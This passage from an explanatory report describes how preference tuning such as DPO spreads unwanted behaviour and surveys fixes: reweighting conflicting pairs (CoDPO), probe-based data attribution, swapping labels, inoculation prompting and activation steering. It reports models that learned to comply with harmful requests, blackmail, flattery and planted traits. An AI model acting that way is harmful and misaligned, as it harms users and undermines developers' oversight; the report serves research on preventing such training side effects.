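| Unwanted spread | The behaviour appears where it doesn't belong | Narrower data | Many parts of the data produce the behaviour, or the model had it already |

LLaMA-3 became less accurate on short questions after training on biographies. It recovered some of that accuracy when Yuan, Chen and colleagues broadened the data with pairs about individual facts. But the added pairs have to favour the right responses. In Karouzos and colleagues' OLMo run, DPO on synthetic pairs lowered the safety score most on violence prompts, which were the kind the pairs covered.

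If the model never shows the behaviour on some kind of query, developers can start with supervised fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour, so that DPO has something to strengthen. But they may not need examples from every subject. In OpenAI's experiment, conversations about health were enough to improve behaviour on other subjects.

ANCHOR is evidence that a moderate limit on drift can help when the model has changed in the wrong way. In DPO, the simplest such limit is a larger β. But limiting drift doesn't correct its direction, so it works best when the preference pairs are mostly right and the model has overfitted to their peculiarities.

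If the pairs favour the wrong thing, developers need to change the pairs or their weights. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) studies DPO data in which some chosen responses do worse than the rejected ones on a separate criterion, such as safety, correctness or length. For small updates, these conflicting pairs tended to make the model worse on that criterion and the remaining pairs tended to counteract this, so the net effect depended on the balance between them.

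The researchers' method, CoDPO, uses this balance to calculate how much less weight to give the conflicting pairs. It also adjusts the margin by which DPO favours the chosen response during training. In all four domains of their main comparison, the model's performance on the separate criterion declined less than with ordinary DPO, and the model still learned most of the preferences.

When preference tuning has unwanted effects on other queries, removing the training pairs responsible sometimes works well. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes a run in which DPO made OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests that it had previously refused. The researchers found the pairs responsible using a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's activations. Retraining without those pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and retraining with their chosen and rejected responses swapped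 reduced it by 78%.

Refusal may be unusually easy to control this way. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that many broad behaviours, with the main exception of refusal, returned after supervised fine-tuning even when the training data contained only coding or only reasoning examples. The researchers' best guess is that almost any such data moves the model into an assistant role, which brings the other behaviours with it.

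Google DeepMind had similar trouble with Gemini's doubts about the date. About 7% of the prompts had a response that mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on the doubts, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with another model's removed the doubts. The same pattern held for blackmail and prompts that led to role-play. This comparison comes from supervised fine-tuning. Together with the larger effect of swapping labels in the OLMo 2 run, it suggests that developers should try replacing bad examples before deleting them.

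Bhalla and colleagues also tested three ways to stop a model from learning a trait without removing whole examples. The first subtracts a multiple of the trait's score from the reward, much as Park and colleagues did with length. The second, inoculation prompting, explicitly asks for the trait in the training prompt, so there is less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit. Developers then leave the request out when they use the model. The third, activation steering, adds the trait to the model's activations during training, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce it.

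These three methods substantially reduced most of the planted traits. Removing individual tokens worked less well for traits such as formality that are not tied to particular words. Among the traits that Goodfire had not planted, the methods only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery about physics.
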